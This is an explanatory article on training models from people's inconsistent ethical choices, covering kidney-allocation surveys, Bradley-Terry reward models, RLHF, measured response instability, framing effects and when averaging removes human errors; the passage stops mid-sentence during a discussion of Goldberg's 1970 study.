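# Learning ethical choices from human decisions that are inconsistent

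## How is a model trained on people's ethical choices?

Some AI systems make or recommend moral decisions, such as which patient should receive a donated organ or whom a self-driving car should protect in a crash. Designers have no agreed moral theory to program into these systems, so they often ask people what they would do in many specific cases and train a model on the answers. The recorded choices and judgments that the model is trained to match are called *human decision data*.

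Training a model on people's ethical choices is harder when those choices are inconsistent. People answer the same question differently on different days, share biases, and change their minds, and some refuse on principle to make the trade-off a question demands. What the model should learn depends on the cause of the inconsistency, which is seldom recorded.

### One kidney and two patients

Kidney allocation has become a standard test case because more patients need a kidney than can receive one, and those who miss out may die waiting. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues showed members of the public pairs of fictional patients and asked which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. In one pair, Patient A had waited 7 years, had no elderly dependents and would gain 5 years of life from the transplant. Patient B had waited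 3 years, had two elderly dependents and would gain 10 years. The profiles also listed body weight and the hours each patient could work after the transplant. Participants chose A 72 percent of the time.

A *pairwise comparison* asks a person to choose between two options, A and B. Each answer becomes one row of data that records A's features, B's features and the person's choice. Researchers use these rows in two main ways.

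One method is *imitation*, training a model to reproduce the choices people made. The model takes both patients as input and outputs the one a person would probably pick, so the task is ordinary classification. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) describes this as the predominant approach to preference learning in machine learning. Imitation can represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, but it needs a lot of data to learn regularities that scoring each patient would build in from the start.

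The other use is to fit a *reward model*, which scores each patient separately. A second system then tries to raise that score. In a hospital network, the second system might be the algorithm that matches donors to patients.

An imitator and a system that maximises a score can behave quite differently on the same data. If 72 percent of people would give a kidney to patient A and 28 percent to patient B, an imitator that draws its answers at those rates gives it to A 72 times in 100, while a system that maximises a score gives it to A every time, so the 28 percent who favoured B have no effect on the outcome. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) notes that an algorithm with fixed patient weights likewise always saves the patient with the higher-scoring profile.

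### From answers to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the *Bradley-Terry model*, the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

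A patient's score is usually a weighted sum of features. Suppose one person's weights are 0.35 for each year of waiting, 0.2 for each dependent, 0.1 for each year of life gained, and zero for body weight and working hours. Patient A scores 2.45 + 0 + 0.5 = 2.95, and Patient B scores 1.05 + 0.4 + 1.0 = 2.45. The gap is 0.5, so the model predicts that this person will choose A about 62 percent of the time.

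Training works backwards from people's answers to the weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines the penalty for each answer as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice. With the weights above, the penalty is 0.47 if the person picks A and 0.97 if the person picks B. Training adjusts the weights until the average penalty over all answers is as low as possible. In a language model, a neural network replaces the weighted sum. It takes a prompt and a reply as input and outputs one number, while the formula and the penalty stay the same.

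*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives a small case with three patients. Suppose 100 people judge each pair, and they pick a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times and b over c 58 times. On a scale where the odds of a choice equal the ratio of two scores, the best-fitting scores are 1.00 for a, 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c. These scores imply 64, 71 and 59 choices out of 100. The fit is close but not exact because two free numbers have to account for three observations. The first and last results alone would imply about 70 choices for a over c, a trivial difference from the observed 72. But the formula assumes that each patient has a single score, so if most people had chosen c over a, no set of scores could have matched all three majorities.

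A Bradley-Terry score reflects how reliably people choose an option, not how much moral worth it has. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that if people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, it doesn't follow that society values the young patient nine times as much. If nearly everyone favours a healthy patient over an otherwise identical one whose skin cancer is in remission, the gap between the scores will be large even if each person thinks the difference matters only slightly. Freedman and colleagues found that the healthy patient's score in this comparison was more than four times the other's, and warned against taking the ratio literally.

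### Where the approach came from

In the United States, a committee sets the priorities of the national kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. In 2016 and 2017, Freedman and colleagues tried to derive such priorities from the public. They first asked 100 people which attributes a policy ought to consider, and the most frequent answers were age, health-related behaviour and general health. Then 289 other people compared all 28 pairings of eight patient profiles. The researchers used the resulting weights only to break ties between matchings that saved the largest possible number of patients, because they had not asked participants whether two favoured patients should outrank three others. Even so, in simulations, patients with the top profile were matched nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Evenly spaced weights in the same order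 gave almost identical results, so the order of the profiles mattered more than the exact weights. The researchers presented the work as a proof of concept and advised against using their weights on real patients.

A much larger dataset came from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Its makers wanted to understand how people decide such cases, but Noothigattu and colleagues used about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million people to automate the decision. They fitted a model to each person's answers, merged the models into one, and picked the outcome that the merged model ranked first.

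The line of research that led to today's chatbots had little to do with ethics at first. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train simulated robots and game-playing agents on tasks that people can recognise when done well but cannot easily demonstrate, which rules out imitation. People compared clips one or two seconds long. A Bradley-Terry reward model learned from their comparisons, while the agent learned to raise the score that the model gave it. Two details matter for moral data. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, whatever the options, and they left out of the database any pair of clips that a person marked as impossible to compare.

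Language-model developers began using this method in 2019. In the classic version that Lambert describes, a model first learns to imitate example replies, and a reward model then learns from human comparisons of replies. Further training raises the first model's scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Developers now combine this with other stages, such as training on tasks with checkable answers.

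### What a single score takes for granted

Giving every patient one number assumes that people's preferences are consistent in certain ways. Decision theorists call these consistency conditions on choices *axioms*.

| Axiom | In plain words | Kidney example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, a person prefers one or holds them equal. | "I cannot compare these two lives" is not a possible answer. |
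| Transitivity | A person who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. | Whoever puts a parent before a long-waiting patient, and that patient before a younger one, puts the parent before the younger one. |
| Independence | A preference for X over Y survives when each becomes a prize in otherwise identical gambles. | Whoever would choose A over B prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. |
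| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. | If twenty more years beat ten, and ten beat dying in surgery, some small enough risk of dying is worth taking for the twenty. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a third option does not change how a person ranks the first two. | Whoever picks A over B does not switch to B because Patient C has joined the list. |

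Benavoli and Azzimonti note that, for a finite set of options, a score that ranks the options as a person does exists if and only if the person's preferences are complete and transitive. Only the order of the scores matters, so any change to the scores that keeps this order represents the person equally well. If the person's preferences over gambles also satisfy independence and continuity, then by the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the person acts as if maximising the average of a score. Lambert treats this theorem as the theoretical justification for designing reward functions, but doubts that people meet its conditions, because their preferences drift and measured preferences may not be transitive.

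Independence is a condition on choices between gambles. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, despite the similar name, is about menus of options and involves no chance. A person might choose Patient A over Patient B for a kidney because A has waited longer. If the menu also includes a Patient C, who has waited longer still but would barely benefit, the same person might decide that waiting time is a poor guide and choose B. That violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Someone who thinks A and B equally deserving, but prefers tossing a coin to simply giving the kidney to either, violates independence, though many people would call that person fair.

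So a violation can be deliberate rather than a lapse in reasoning. For example, a person who refuses to accept any chance, however small, of some forbidden outcome violates continuity. Violations are also common. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) cites decades of experiments in which people systematically depart from transitivity and from independence of irrelevant alternatives.

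### Four ways to get the same contradiction

Suppose a participant chooses Patient A over Patient B on Monday, then chooses B from the same pair on Thursday. The dataset then holds two rows with identical features and opposite answers. With no other data, a Bradley-Terry model fits these rows best by giving both patients the same score.

The contradiction may be *noise*, which is variation unrelated to anything the person considers relevant. The two options may have seemed about equally good, so that mood or attention decided the choice. In that case, equal scores are a reasonable interpretation of the person's choices.

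The inconsistency may also come from *bias*, an error that leans the same way each time. For example, a participant who always picks the patient on the left will change their answer if the researchers swap the patients' sides between sessions. Without the swap, the participant would give the same answer twice, and the bias would look like a firm conviction. Boerstler and colleagues shuffled positions in this way, and Freedman and colleagues reversed the order for half of their participants. These precautions keep the bias from favouring one patient overall, but they do not show which individual answers it produced.

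A third participant has had a *change of mind*. After thinking about what happens to B's dependents, this person gives them more weight, so Monday's answer is out of date. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty people about kidney allocation, and four changed their opinions during the discussion.

The last participant holds that nobody may rank two people in need by their families or their prospects, and that both must have an equal chance. This is a *constraint*, a rule a person will not break for any gain, or for any gain below a very high threshold. The survey requires a choice, so the participant tosses a coin on both days and gives different answers while following the same rule. The model uses only scores, and equal scores mean that the patients' merits are equal, which is a comparison this participant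 refuses to make.

In the interviews, some people treated fairness as a constraint on which features may count at all, and some would use certain features only to break ties. Philosophers disagree about whether a sufficiently elaborate utility function could represent such rules, but the utility functions in common use are simple weighted sums.

Models fitted to a person's choices can disagree with one another even when the person follows a fixed rule. Boerstler and colleagues simulated participants who followed a strict order of priority, starting with the longest wait, then using the number of elderly dependents to break ties, and so on. These participants never contradicted themselves, yet models fitted to their separate sessions of about sixty answers agreed, on average, on only 88 to 90 percent of all possible pairs. The remaining disagreement arose because the models were fitted to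 too few answers and were of types ill-suited to the rule.

If the inconsistency comes from noise, the remedy is to collect more answers. If it comes from bias, the remedy is to correct for it, and if the person changed their mind, to trust the later answer. A constraint calls for a different kind of model, or for a lottery. Guessing the wrong cause causes problems in practice. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations of one method of picking the most informative next question. The method still beat random questions when people wavered over close calls, but it lost that advantage when the model was badly unsuited to how people decided.

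Longer records of people's choices can show how their answers change without showing why. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed 404 people through three to five sessions and could group them by how their answers shifted. Some came to rely on fewer features over time, perhaps because they were tired or because they were forming a considered view. The choices fitted both explanations, so the researchers concluded that people would have to be asked for their reasons.

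## How often do people contradict themselves on moral questions?

The most direct measure of inconsistency is *response instability*, which is how often a person answers the same question differently when asked again. It is close to zero for kidney questions with an obvious answer. On hard ones, people give something other than their usual answer roughly 10 to 20 percent of the time.

### The same kidney question, up to twenty times

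Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies in which people answered 60 kidney questions per session, for up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six questions appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers wrote three of the six to have an obvious answer and three to divide people. They dropped anyone who answered fewer than 300 questions, which left 19 participants in the first study and 52 in the second.

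Stability here is the share of times a person gave their own more frequent answer. Someone who picks Patient A in 16 of 20 showings scores 80 percent, and the score cannot fall below 50 percent. On the obvious questions, the average was 99 percent or more in both studies. On the three hard questions in the second study, it was 86, 86 and 88 percent, the last for the pair of patients introduced earlier. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to all six questions.

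These scores make people look more consistent than a simple retest would. If someone has an 88 percent chance of choosing A each time they are asked a question, independent of their earlier answers, two of their answers will disagree 21 percent of the time (2 × 0.88 × 0.12). Most surveys of this kind ask each question only once, so they cannot detect this inconsistency.

Accidental answers explain little of the inconsistency. In the second study, participants could change each choice when asked to confirm it, but did so less than 2 percent of the time. Haste doesn't explain it either, because people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. On the pair above, they took an average of 12.4 seconds for those answers and 9.1 seconds for their usual ones. The amount of information mattered less than one might expect. In one of the obvious questions, the patients differed on five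 features, as many as in each of the hard ones, and stability was still 99 percent.

The best predictor of whether a person switched answers was the gap between the two patients' scores in a Bradley-Terry model fitted to that person's answers. People switched more often when the gap was small. For the hard questions, the correlation between gap and stability was 0.43. Some of these people may have been indifferent between the two patients, although, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, the result still matters to the patients.

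The researchers also measured consistency with the questions that did not repeat. They fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models would pick the same patient across all possible pairs. In the second study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80 percent of pairs, only a little more than the 73 percent for models of two different people. But this disagreement between sessions overstates how inconsistent people were, since even the models of simulated participants who never contradicted themselves agreed on only about 89 percent.

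### A larger study

Keswani and colleagues used a similar design with many more people. They recruited 1,410 and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, of whom 132 completed all five. Sessions were about two days apart and took 22 minutes on average. The people who stayed and passed every attention check were probably more careful than those who left, so the results may understate how often people in general contradict themselves.

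Each session again had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice. The profiles now had eight features, including past violent crimes, drinking before diagnosis and the chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney. The six repeated comparisons had three levels of difficulty. In the easiest two, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the next two, each patient had the advantage on two features and the rest were equal. In the hardest two, each patient had the advantage on four features.

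On average, participants departed from their more frequent answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the question, and they were steadiest on the two easiest questions. A rate of 20 percent is more than halfway to what random answers would produce. Someone who tossed a coin every time would still favour one patient by luck. If they saw each question six times, as participants with three sessions did, they would depart from their more frequent answer 34 percent of the time on average. With ten showings, the average would be 38 percent.

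The researchers also measured *model stability*, which asks whether a model fitted to one session makes the same predictions as a model fitted to another. They compared the two models on 10,000 random pairs of patients and corrected for the agreement that luck would produce:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85 percent of pairs, and chance alone would give 50 percent, the score is 0.7. Scores fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12).

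Splitting the participants at the median on each measure produced four groups.

| Repeated answers | Models of successive sessions | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They started with few features and leaned more and more on the most important one. |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They started with more features, then narrowed in the same way. |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They used many features throughout, and the weights changed little. |
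| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They used the most features, and the weights kept shifting. |

A median split labels about half the participants unstable however steady they are, so the table does not show that 153 people were erratic. The correlation of 0.65 between the two measures is unsurprising because they overlap. Someone who wavers on repeated questions probably wavers on the others too, and a model fitted to that person's 60 answers will differ from session to session even if their priorities don't change.

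### Is it random?

Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is more than random noise because it follows a pattern. Participants changed their answers more often when a question was difficult for them, as measured by the gap between the two patients' scores under that participant's own weights. They also changed their answers more often if they used many features or took longer to decide. Lapses of attention that were equally likely on every question would not produce these links.

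The argument rules out the constant rate of random answers that Christiano and colleagues assumed, but not random noise that increases as the choice gets closer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person with fixed weights still gives inconsistent answers at random, and does so more often when the two options' scores are closer. This would produce the same link between inconsistency and difficulty that the researchers found.

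The timing gives better evidence that something really changed. If a person's weights were fixed, a model of the first session should match a model of the fifth as well as it matches a model of the second. Instead, the models agreed slightly less as the gap between sessions grew. For the least stable group, a model trained on one session also made more errors as the participant answered more questions. This trend was statistically significant for models trained on three of the four sessions tested and narrowly missed significance for the other. People's priorities seem to have drifted, but the drift was small compared with their ordinary inconsistency on close calls.

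### Tired or settled?

The two groups with stable answers used fewer features over time. They may have grown tired, in which case a designer should trust the early answers, when participants were still weighing everything. Or they may have been settling on a view, which would make the later answers the ones to trust.

Both explanations predict the same choices. In each, the most important feature gains weight, other features lose weight, and answers become easier to predict. More sessions of the same kind would therefore not show which explanation is correct.

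After the fifth session, the researchers also asked participants to rate how much each feature had influenced them. People with stable answers tended to credit more features than their choices reflected. They may have skipped features they cared about because they were tired, but they could also have sincerely considered a feature relevant while hardly ever letting it decide. Because participants gave these ratings only once, at the end, the ratings can't show when someone stopped using a feature or what they were thinking at the time.

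### The effect on trained models

Keswani and colleagues then trained models to predict the participants' choices. One was a Bradley-Terry model with a small neural network in place of the weighted sum, fitted to 80 percent of a person's answers and tested on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable, and 11 points higher than for the two mixed groups. The researchers also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everyone's answers, pooled. The difference between the least and most stable groups shrank to 5 points, but GPT-2 made more errors in every group than the models fitted to individuals.

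Some of the extra error is unavoidable, because even a model that had learned a person's weights perfectly could not predict which option that person would choose when wavering on a close call. A higher error rate therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned the person's values incorrectly.

These models copy some people much better than others. They did best with participants who relied on few features and worst with those who weighed many. A hospital may well not want its system to reflect the first group more faithfully.

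### Older moral dilemmas

Kidney questions could be unusually hard to answer consistently, because the profiles are lists of numbers. Psychologists have more often used *sacrificial dilemmas*, short stories in which someone can save several people by causing the death of one. In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person in front of it.

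In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six such dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". Between the two sessions, 49 percent of ratings changed. Most of these changes were small, but 14 percent of all ratings crossed the midpoint, so that the person now favoured what they had earlier opposed, or the reverse. This share ranged from 8 percent to 20 percent across the six dilemmas. Ratings that crossed the midpoint moved by 3.6 points on average, which is more than a slight shift.

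The correlation between first and second ratings of the dilemmas was 0.66, similar to what other researchers had found for several moral questionnaires. Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, also found that dilemmas and two questionnaires were similarly stable on three measures. When judgments changed, Rehren could not easily explain it by people having changed their minds for a reason. This weakens the explanation that people are inconsistent because they reflect between sessions and come back with a better answer.

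### When the questions are only similar

Few of the datasets behind today's chatbots repeat questions on purpose. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental repeats and near-repeats in two of them, PRISM and PluriHarms. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that uses a reward model.) In PRISM, people score chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms they rate how harmful a request to a chatbot is on a scale from 0 to 100.

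The paper divides annotators' responses into four kinds, drawing on decades of survey research. In one classic finding from the 1960s, people answered the same political questions months apart, and their answers differed so much that many seemed to have had no opinion.

| Kind of response | What lies behind the answer | Example from PRISM | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference and answers because the task demands it. | The same polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100. | Leave it out or give it less weight. |
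| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out. | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54. | Ask the question better and interpret the answer with caution. |
| Measurement artifact | The person misread the task or the scale. | A reply that merely repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1. | Repair the task or screen the annotators. |
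| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, which may still be forming. | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85. | Use it for training. |

The examples come from 44 cases in which one person had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as genuine. These shares don't show how common each kind is among ratings in general, because every case was selected for being inconsistent. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly care about the content. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, largely because they could not imagine anyone having a preference about them.

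For the wider search, Ghafouri and colleagues used software that measures how similar two texts are in meaning. They counted a person as inconsistent who rated two similar prompts at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms this happened in 240 of 673 comparisons, or 36 percent. For PRISM the paper gives two rates at the same similarity threshold, 20 percent of 683 pairs in the main results and 55 percent of 43,933 pairs in a robustness check. It is therefore hard to say how common the problem is there.

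Comparing ratings of similar prompts is a poor test of consistency unless the differences between the prompts are irrelevant, and here they were often relevant. The 673 comparisons came from only seven pairs of prompts. After reading the pairs closely, the researchers concluded that the prompts in four of them, which supplied 392 of the comparisons, should receive different ratings. In one of these pairs, the first prompt was about how a particular school records grades, and the second was about what personal details it keeps about its pupils. A person who rated the second 20 points more harmful would count as inconsistent in the 36 percent figure, even though the researchers expected it to score higher.

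The other three pairs are a fairer test. The researchers judged that the prompts in each pair made the same request in different words, yet a person's two ratings still differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent of cases. The rate was 5 percent for two harmless questions about executives at a bank, and 24 percent for two requests to push a nuclear reactor's output while overriding its safety systems. One person rated the first reactor request 100 and the second 0. Even these pairs may not be truly equivalent, because one reactor request referred to ignoring alarms and the other to maximising power, and only one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

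In the paper, removing highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. The researchers measured inconsistency in yet another way. They sorted prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. They then split the annotators at the median of this ratio, drew groups of five, and compared the majority verdicts.

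"Highly inconsistent" in this result therefore means the upper half of annotators, and the measure does not check whether anyone answered the same question twice. Ratings within a theme can vary because the prompts differ. Someone who gives a kidney to the patient who has waited longer in one pair and to the parent in another has not contradicted themselves. Neither has someone who rates a mild prompt about self-harm at 20 and a graphic one at 95.

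The measure may also favour strict raters. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign that inconsistency tends towards permissiveness. But a person who rates nearly everything in a dangerous theme close to 100 has little room to vary, and so will look consistent. Part of the 18.6 percent could therefore come from replacing a mixed panel with a stricter one. Groups of five would also disagree on borderline prompts by chance, and the paper does not report how many verdicts would change if half the annotators were removed at random. The result shows that the choice of annotators matters a great deal, but not that a fifth of the labels were wrong. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

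### Order, wording and the way of asking

Psychologists test whether irrelevant details sway moral judgment by deliberately changing one, such as the order in which people consider two cases. People who judge the footbridge case first are more inclined to condemn diverting the trolley than people who judge the trolley case first.

People also judge cases differently when they see them side by side. When people see the trolley and footbridge cases separately, most approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the person, although both acts kill one to save five. In experiments by Barak Corren (2016) and colleagues, participants who considered the cases together tended to treat them alike, either accepting both acts because they save more lives or rejecting both because they involve doing harm. This looks less like an error than the other effects do, since noticing that two cases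 are similar is a good reason to reconsider them, and the side-by-side answer may be the more considered one. But it is a problem for a dataset, because the same person can give either answer depending on whether the researcher presents the cases separately or together.

Which of two options people judge more moral can depend on whether they are asked to rate the options or compare them. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, found such reversals in six studies with 719 people, who judged pairs of actions in sacrificial dilemmas. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (Lemli and Landy, 2025) found the same kind of reversal in three studies with 500 people, who judged pairs of treatments, one more effective and the other better for the patient's quality of life.

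One method was a *matching task*, in which participants filled in a missing value to make two options equally good. Participants gave effectiveness more priority in matching tasks than when they chose between the treatments or rated them. They also gave it more priority when they saw the treatments together than one after the other. A kidney allocation model trained on ratings of single patients might therefore rank patients differently from one trained on pairwise comparisons, even if both learned from the same people in the same week.

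Adding a third option can also change people's choices. In the *attraction effect*, an option that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, makes people more likely to choose A. For example, adding a Patient C who resembles Patient A but has waited less and would gain fewer years could make people more likely to choose A, which would violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Ethical choice reversals* (2024) found that the effect varied in ethical decisions, partly because people ranked the features differently. C cannot make A look better to people who do not consider C worse than A.

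Many framing experiments cannot measure how many people contradict themselves, because they show each wording to a different group. If approval is 10 percentage points higher in the group that sees the first wording, that could mean 10 percent of people would switch from yes to no on seeing the second, or that 30 percent would switch that way and 20 percent the other way. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore tested four kinds of framing effect on the same people, and concluded that the results strengthened the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

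Other researchers are more optimistic about moral intuition. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* describes an experiment in which people decided how many civilians it would be right to sacrifice in 21 versions of a war dilemma. Each person answered all 21 twice, with a change the second time in who had taken part willingly. The researchers expected judgments to shift between the two sets, since consent is morally relevant, but to follow a consistent order of preference within each. The paper's conclusion that intuitive judgments are coherent is compatible with the reversals above, because a person can rank options consistently whenever a question is asked one way and still rank them in a different, equally consistent order when it is asked another way.

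## When does averaging over many choices remove human errors?

Averaging removes errors that differ from one answer to the next, but it keeps errors that most people share and can make them more frequent. If people disagree because they hold different values, their answers may contain no errors. Averaging those answers then settles the disagreement by a rule that the model's designers may not know they are using.

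### One judge who sometimes guesses

Suppose a doctor knows which of two patients should get a kidney, but is distracted in 40 percent of cases and picks at random. Half of the random picks are right, so the doctor chooses the wrong patient 20 percent of the time. A model that imitates a long record of these decisions will learn to give the right patient a probability of 0.8. It will also be wrong 20 percent of the time if it samples its answers from these probabilities, but it will avoid all of these errors if it always gives its most probable answer.

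Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Transcendence*. They assumed a model with unlimited data and an expert who answers at random with some fixed probability and otherwise gives the best answer. The model outperforms the expert if its *temperature*, which controls how random its answers are, is low enough. At temperature 1, a model draws answers at the rates it has learned. In the usual formula, a lower temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. The doctor's 80 and 20 percent become 94 and 6 percent at a temperature of 0.5, and 99.6 and 0.4 percent at 0.25. At temperatures close to zero, the model almost always gives its most probable answer.

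The same researchers proved that a model cannot outperform its best expert at temperature 1 if all the experts judge the same cases equally often. The model learns how often the experts give each answer on average, so its expected performance is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best expert's. At a low temperature, the model gives the answer with the most support among the experts. This amounts to a vote, which can outperform every individual expert if they make their mistakes on different cases.

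A low temperature also suppresses minority views, such as that of the 28 percent who would give the kidney to patient B. It affects the rarer answers in the same way whether they are mistakes or sincere views, and the answer rates aren't enough to distinguish the two.

### The chess evidence

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, where ratings measure skill. They trained neural networks on games from lichess.org, whose records for the first ten months of 2023 contain about a billion games. Each network was trained only on games by players rated below a cap of 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. Its data consisted of the moves and the result of each game, without the rules of chess or the players' ratings. The researchers then rated each network by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

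At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at a rating of around 1,500, well above anyone they had learned from, but they lost this advantage at higher temperatures. The gain came largely from a small share of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits how weak players often lose, by playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so the most common move is seldom a blunder.

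The network capped at 1,500 did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1,500 does not resemble a 2,000 player who does. In support, they found that the moves people chose in common positions varied least in the data capped at 1,500. Three datasets are too few to establish the explanation, but it is plausible. Very good players may have ideas that nobody in the data has, and averaging over the data cannot produce those ideas. The researchers describe their result as the removal of errors, with no evidence of new reasoning.

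### Independent errors and shared ones

If five people each give the wrong answer 20 percent of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are right:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.94

If five people answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is wrong 20 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about 6 percent of the time. But if a shared bias, such as a preference for inaction, makes each person wrong 60 percent of the time on a certain kind of question, the same calculation gives a majority that is wrong about 68 percent of the time. Asking more people lowers the majority's error rate in the first case and raises it in the second.

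| Each answer wrong | Majority of 5 wrong | Majority of 25 wrong | Majority of 101 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | under 0.1% | practically never |
| 45% | 41% | 31% | 16% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |

Averaging also fails to remove errors that participants make on the same questions, even if they answer most questions correctly. If a misleading patient profile fools everyone on 20 percent of questions, and everyone is right on the rest, the majority will be wrong on 20 percent of questions no matter how many participants are added.

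The doctor in the first example could not have been biased in this sense, because random guesses between two patients are right half the time. Even a doctor who guessed on 99 percent of cases would choose the right patient slightly more than half the time. The proof for a single noisy expert therefore assumes that the expert's errors come from random guessing. If the doctor underrated older patients in every close case, the model's most probable answer would underrate them too, without the doctor's occasional lapses in their favour.

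The same limit applies to asking one person repeatedly. On hard kidney questions, people depart from their own usual answer up to about 20 percent of the time. At a 20 percent rate, if the departures are independent, the majority of five answers matches the person's usual answer 94 percent of the time. The usual answer may still be wrong, or one the person would not defend on reflection.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform the people it imitates, each of which depends on a different property of the data.

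| Route | What the data must contain | Kidney example |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Errors that are independent of one another | Doctors misread different patient files. |
| Selection | People who answer more often on subjects they know well | Kidney specialists supply most of the judgments about survival. |
| Generalisation | Pieces of knowledge that fit together, with enough examples of how to combine them | One source knows a drug's side effects and another knows which patients take it. |

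The tests of all three used simulated experts who wrote about invented facts. In the denoising test, each expert knew only 20 percent of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on text from 100 such experts answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, it did little better than a single expert.

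Experts who are wrong 80 percent of the time can still reach the right answer by voting when a question has many possible wrong answers. If 20 experts name the right country and the other 80 spread their guesses over dozens of countries, the right country still gets the most votes. A pairwise comparison has only one wrong answer, so every error is a vote for it. In that case, a majority improves on individuals only if each person is right more than half the time.

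Abreu and colleagues note that people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, so a simple vote doesn't remove them. Averaging can still work if people contribute mainly on subjects they know. In their second test, each expert knew 1 or 10 percent of the facts but wrote mainly about those, and the model became almost perfectly accurate once there were enough experts. A typical moral survey doesn't meet this condition because it asks everyone the same questions, so people who have never seen a dialysis ward answer questions about dialysis as often as those who work in one.

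Generalisation was harder. A model correctly answered 34 percent of questions that required one fact from each of two experts, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing strategy. Its accuracy rose to more than 60 percent when it was allowed to write out the intermediate step.

### Formulas that outperform judges

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, found a version of this effect when he reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists. They had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using eleven personality test scores for each of 861 patients. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the true diagnoses. He then checked each psychologist and the matching formula against those diagnoses. The formula was more accurate in 86 percent of these comparisons, but the margin was small, with an average correlation with the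 diagnosis of 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists.

The formulas won because a formula gives the same answer to the same case every time, while a clinician gets tired, bored or distracted. But a weighted sum also loses any real insight that it cannot express. Goldberg used an equation that separates the two effects:

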